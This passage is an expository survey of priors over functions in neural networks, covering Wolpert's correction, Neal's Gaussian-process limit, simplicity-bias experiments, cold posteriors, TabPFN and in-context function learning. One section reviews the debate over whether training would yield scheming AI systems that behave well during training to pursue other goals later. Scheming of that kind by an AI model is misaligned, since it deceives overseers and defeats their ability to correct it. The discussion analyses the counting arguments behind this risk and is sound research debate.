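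Continuous weights behave similarly. Changing the sign of both weights in f(x) = v · tanh(wx) gives the same function, and setting either weight to zero gives a flat line at zero. If v and w have independent standard normal priors, the slope at x = 0, which is vw, has a 22% chance of lying within 0.1 of zero. A normal prior on the slope with the same variance would make that chance only 8%.

A wider prior on w is no more neutral, because it favors steep curves. If w has a standard deviation of 100, there is a 98% chance that the curve completes more than 99% of its rise or fall by x = 1, so nearly every function looks like a sudden step at zero. A flat prior on w gives an improper posterior, as it did for the rate of an exponential decay, because noisy data never rule out a step.

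### The most probable weights and the most probable function

People often train a network by looking for its most probable weights. With normal noise and a normal prior on the weights, this means minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on the squared weights, called weight decay. Wolpert pointed out in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* (1993) that users usually care about the function, and that the most probable weights need not produce the most probable function.

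The reason is the change-of-variables formula. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and list the network's outputs at all of them as φ₁, φ₂, and so on. In the simplest case there are as many weights as outputs on the list. The posterior density of the function is then

p(function given data) ∝ p(w given data) / J(w), where J(w) = |det(∂φᵢ/∂wⱼ)|

assuming that every function comes from the same number of equally probable weight settings. To find the most probable function, training should therefore minimise

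−log p(w given data) + log J(w)

The second term is Wolpert's correction. It is constant when the outputs depend linearly on the weights, so it makes no difference in an ordinary linear model.

In his example, each input switches on a single weight, and the output is tanh(w). The derivative is 1/cosh²(w), so the correction is −2 log cosh(w), which pushes the weight away from zero. The table uses Wolpert's noise level, a standard deviation of 0.71, and a penalty of 0.6w²:

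| Way of choosing the output | No data | One measurement of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the most probable weight | 0 | 0.30 |
| Most probable output | −0.91 or 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Posterior mean of the output | 0 | 0.27 |

The normal prior on the weight is densest near zero, but the prior it implies for the output peaks near −1 and 1 because tanh maps all large weights to outputs close to those values.

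The posterior mean is the same whether the analyst averages over weights or over functions. Multiplying the prior on the weights by J(w) would make ordinary training find the most probable function, but Wolpert shows that it would also change the posterior mean. Multiplying a flat prior by J(w) gives essentially Bornkamp's functional uniform prior, with a sum over all inputs in place of his integral.

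The output scale is also just one way to label the functions. If the analyst recorded the inverse tanh of each output, the label would be w itself and the correction would vanish. Wolpert's argument is therefore strongest against reporting a single most probable answer, and he says it doesn't favour any particular prior over functions.

Wolpert also uses the correction to defend some common ways of simplifying networks. When a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. J(w) is then zero, and the density of the function is infinite unless the prior on the weights compensates. The same can happen when several units compute the same thing, or when the network ignores an input. He takes this as a reason to try removing units and inputs. But if the prior doesn't compensate at all, these functions have the highest posterior density regardless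 of the data, so he suggests a compromise that adds two constants for the analyst to choose.

### Very wide networks

In 1994 Radford Neal showed that the usual weight prior turns into a Gaussian process as a network with one hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Write the network with N hidden units as

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼx)

where h is the fixed curve and all the weights have independent normal priors with mean zero.

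1. At any input, f(x) is a sum of N independent random terms with the same distribution.
2. If every vⱼ had the same fixed variance, the variance of the sum would grow with N. Neal therefore gives each vⱼ a variance of ω²/N.
3. By the central limit theorem, the heights at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal as N grows, so the limit is a Gaussian process. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = ω² · average of h(a + ux) h(a + ux′)

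The average runs over the prior on a and u. If h is a step from −1 to 1 and both of these weights have standard normal priors, the kernel has a simple form:

k(x, x′) = ω² (1 − 2θ/π), where θ = |arctan x − arctan x′|

The heights at x = 0 and x = 1 then have a correlation of 0.5, while those at 10 and 11 have a correlation of 0.994. The functions change quickly near the origin and are almost constant far from it. If the analyst records x in units a tenth the size, the inputs 0 and 1 become 0 and 10, and the correlation between their heights falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Even with infinitely many hidden units, the prior depends on the choice of origin and unit for x, as it did with independent normal priors on the two coefficients of a straight line.

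The limit makes the prior on functions explicit, so an analyst can inspect the kernel and use the exact formulas for a Gaussian process. Later researchers extended Neal's result to networks with many layers.

### Measuring the prior over functions

Researchers can estimate a finite network's prior over functions by drawing random weights many times and recording which functions appear. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018 and found a strong preference for simple functions. Their networks used units that output the larger of zero and their input. Changing the prior on these networks' weights barely affected the preference, so it was hard to show that the preference, and not some other property of the networks, was responsible for good predictions.

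Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this difficulty by using tanh units, for which a wider weight prior weakens the preference. Their main network has ten layers of 40 units, seven binary inputs and one binary output, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, as with the perceptron. For each of several prior widths σ_w between 1 and 8, they sampled the weights 100 million times. They measured a function's complexity K by estimating how short a standard compression method could make the list of its 128 outputs.

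At σ_w = 1, the probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(−K). But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, because most lists of outputs have no pattern and can't be shortened much. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is therefore proportional to

2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

Setting α = 0 gives every function equal weight, which puts nearly all the probability on the most complex functions. With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found that this total was nearly constant across levels at σ_w = 1. Even a small drop to α = 0.9 would make a level of complexity 100 bits higher about 1,000 times as probable.

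The cancellation fails at σ_w = 8. The simplest functions still have about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but there are so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produce a complex one.

The σ_w = 1 prior resembles Carnap's m*, with levels of complexity in place of numbers of heads. It is thus close to indifferent between levels of complexity, although nobody chose it by applying the principle. The levels depend on how one measures complexity, but Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results.

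They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Any such training set is fitted by 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹). For each target function, they started from 1,000 random sets of weights and adjusted each set in small steps, using stochastic gradient descent, until the network made no training errors. For simple targets, networks with the narrow prior (σ_w = 1) made far fewer test errors than those with the wide prior (σ_w = 8). The narrow prior typically led to functions simpler than the target, and the wide one to functions more complex than it. Both did poorly on very complex targets, and choosing uniformly among all the functions that fit did no better than chance.

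Bayes' rule also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of the inputs, it fits 64 examples with probability about 0.1%. Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied the average by the measured prior. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that training found, for both prior widths and several sizes of training set. This is good evidence that the weight prior explains much of what these small networks learn.

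The evidence from larger problems is less direct. On the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, test errors rose with a wider weight prior or more layers. A wider prior also made random networks produce more complex functions. But Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the likelihoods for these data sets, so they couldn't repeat the Bayesian prediction. They studied classification, where functions are countable. Regression with real-valued outputs would need another definition of complexity. The researchers also think gradient descent adds useful biases, especially in large models, that the prior on the initial weights doesn't capture.

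### Volume in place of program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, relates these results to Solomonoff's prior. He starts from a uniform prior over all the weights in a large box. Choose a reference setting w* and a tolerance ε, and find the share of the box's volume in which the network's log probabilities, in bits, stay within ε of those at w* for every input. The cost of the reference function is

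C = −log₂(share of the volume)

A function that takes up a millionth of the box costs about 20 bits, and one that takes up half of it costs 1 bit. Bushnaq proves that, after N predictions of yes-or-no labels,

total loss of the Bayesian network ≤ total loss of the reference function + C + Nε

The proof keeps only the part of the box close to the reference function, and discarding the rest can only increase the calculated loss. The bound holds even when the training and test inputs come from different distributions.

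The quantity C corresponds to program length in Solomonoff's theory, and the network's architecture corresponds to the programming language, so choosing an architecture raises the same problem as choosing a language. Bushnaq conjectures that predicting with programs on an ordinary computer would work almost as well as predicting with a network. He doubts that the converse holds for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network also covers families of polynomials, and he doesn't expect a uniform prior on their coefficients to act like one on programs. His bound applies to exact Bayesian averaging over the weights, which requires too much computation for large networks and differs from ordinary training.

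### When the usual weight prior predicts poorly

Bayesian averaging with the standard normal prior has not always predicted well. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Setting T below 1 makes the distribution more concentrated, and they called the result a cold posterior. Image and text classifiers predicted better with T well below 1 than with T = 1, and they suspected that the prior was the cause. When they drew an image network's weights from a standard normal prior, the network typically assigned nearly all images to the same few classes.

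Later work found that the prior was only part of the explanation. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled from the posterior with a much more accurate method that took much more computation. They found little need for cold posteriors and traced most of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues studied the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way and built priors to resemble them. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold-posterior effect in fully connected networks, but priors with correlations between neighbouring weights slightly increased it in a deeper type of image network. The poor predictions show that treating the weights alike doesn't guarantee a sensible prior on functions, but they don't prove that independent normal priors are at fault in every network.

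A more direct response is to start with the prior on functions. In 2022 Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues chose a Gaussian process with the behaviour they wanted, then adjusted the prior on the weights until random networks produced similar functions. This lets an analyst state assumptions about the function itself, such as its smoothness or typical height. The analyst still has to decide what those assumptions are, including which kernel and length scale to use.

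### Do most networks that fit the data predict badly?

A dispute about the future behaviour of AI systems depends on the difference between counting functions and counting weights. Some researchers worry that AI systems might scheme, that is, behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting this is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

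Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. After 992 training examples, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit. Only one in 19,999 of these gives the right answer to any new problem, so a network equally likely to learn any of them would almost always get new problems wrong, yet networks do learn to add.

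Networks can represent bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain the failure. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on other data. Goldstein's team found many such networks close to a normally trained one. The bad networks scored below 53% on new data, compared with 98.5% for the normal one and 50% for guessing.

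Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid. They say dice are poor evidence for it, because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. A uniform distribution over every orientation a die could land in would predict that it sometimes balances on a corner. However, the addition example only refutes assigning equal probability to each function. In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that simple functions correspond to more settings of the network's weights, so counting settings doesn't predict that networks fail to learn.

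Suppose a network's weights contain 1,000 bits. A general rule fixes 100 of them and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings give that rule. Other settings follow the rule on the training data but use a table of arbitrary answers for 64 new yes-or-no inputs. Storing the answers takes 64 bits, and making the network use the table takes, say, 10 more.

| What one counts | General rule | Rule with a table of answers |
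|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | about 2⁶⁴ |
| Settings of the weights | 2⁹⁰⁰ | 2⁶⁴ × 2⁸²⁶ = 2⁸⁹⁰ |

Most functions that fit the training data use a table, but the general rule has 1,024 times as many settings as all of them combined. If the table didn't need 10 extra bits, the two totals would be equal, so the result depends on how the architecture uses its bits. Mingard and colleagues measured a near-cancellation at σ_w = 1, which suggests that real networks can be close to such a tie before training, and that the data then rule out most of the functions that are wrong on many inputs.

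Counting weights also requires a distribution over them. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the same architecture learned well or badly depending on the width of the prior. The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares these arguments to Bertrand's chords. One commenter on it proposes counting all the settings of a huge network in a fixed floating-point format, the usual way computers store real numbers. But that format has as many numbers between 0.001 and 0.002 as between 1 and 2, so counting each setting equally gives a prior that is roughly flat on the logarithm of a weight's size. A flat density on the weight itself would make the second interval 1,000 times as probable as the first.

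According to the post, the weight count is a more reasonable starting point than a count of goals, but it probably doesn't determine what training will produce, because the process that selects an outcome can matter more than the number of possibilities. For example, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might produce legs, yet evolution reliably produces animals with legs.

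Defenders of the argument about goals say that it survives the correction, because even after weighting goals by simplicity they expect the unwanted ones that fit the training data to have far more total weight than the wanted ones. A critic in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay asks what the counting then contributes, since the conclusion comes from the weights. Nearly all possible values for a coin's chance of heads are wrong, for example, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can still be confident that the chance is close to 0.6. The success of networks at addition is strong evidence against one uniform prior, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would scheme, because neither side has measured the relevant weights for goals.

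### Learning a prior from simulated data

Some recent regression models avoid a prior on weights by learning from simulated problems. The best known is TabPFN, from Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg, which makes predictions for tables of data. Its designers write a program that generates artificial data sets, and train a network on millions of these. For each one, the network receives some of the rows with their outputs and predicts the output y′ at another input x′. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

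−log q(y′ given x′ and the data)

where q is the probability the network assigns. For any fixed data set and new input, this average is lowest when q equals the posterior distribution of y′, with the simulator as the prior. A perfectly trained network would therefore give the Bayesian answer without anyone writing down a prior density or computing a posterior. On a new table it makes its predictions directly, with no further adjustment of its weights.

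The TabPFN version published in *Nature* in January 2025 handles regression and classification for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. It was trained on more than 100 million simulated data sets, in which random causal networks generate the columns. TabPFN-2.5, released that November, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

The simulator makes the prior easy to inspect, but its designers still have to decide how often each kind of function appears. Take the earlier example with candidates x, x² and 1/2 and two measurements. If the simulator picks each candidate equally often, a perfectly trained network predicts 2.90 at x = 2. If the simulator first chooses between lines and curves, the network predicts 3.26. Training on more simulated data only brings the network closer to the answer its simulator implies.

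A simulator lets its designers include detailed knowledge about real tables, such as irrelevant columns or sudden jumps, without having to express it as a formula. They can also compare simulators by testing the trained networks on real data. TabPFN's accuracy is therefore evidence that its simulator resembles many real problems, but it doesn't support the claim that treating possibilities equally was the right starting point.

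### The function priors of language models

Language models can also do regression from examples. A user lists input-output pairs in the prompt, followed by a new input, and the model predicts its output without any change to the model's weights. Nobody designed a prior for this task, so researchers have to infer one from the model's predictions.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models learn functions from examples in a prompt, mainly using three Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. They drew random functions of one to four inputs from Gaussian processes with either very rough or very smooth kernels, and added noise. Each prompt contained up to 49 examples. The models' errors fell with more examples, and often approached those of a Gaussian process that used the correct kernel. The two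 larger models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than the smallest.

Akata and colleagues also found that the models did much better than a nearest-neighbour rule, which repeats the output of the closest example. This is a weak test. The functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001, so the nearest-neighbour rule can never have a lower expected error than always guessing zero. The models' closeness to the Gaussian process is more informative.

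To infer the prior, they calculated how probable each prediction was under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one input, all three models' predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel, whether the true functions were rough or smooth. For two inputs, the predictions were most probable under a smoother kernel, and for three and four inputs, under the smoothest one.

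The result for one input may partly reflect the rough kernel's wide error bars, which mean that a prediction loses little probability for being some distance from the centre. When Akata and colleagues applied the same test to a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel, its predictions also appeared more probable under the rough one. Correcting for this made the language models' predictions look smoother in some cases, but they still fitted shorter length scales better, which suggests that the models' priors favour functions that change fairly quickly. Wide error bars favour rough kernels, so the shift towards smoothness with more inputs is harder to attribute to them.

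Akata and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-weight model further on smooth functions of one input, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They trained one version to reproduce the correct outputs and another with a reward that depended on its error. Both kinds of training moved the model's predictions towards the smooth kernel and brought its errors closer to those of the Gaussian process. After training on correct outputs, the predictions for rough functions tended to fit the Gaussian processes less well than before, while training by reward improved the fit for both smooth and rough functions. The original preference for rough functions therefore came from earlier training or from the architecture, and a modest amount of new data was enough to change it.
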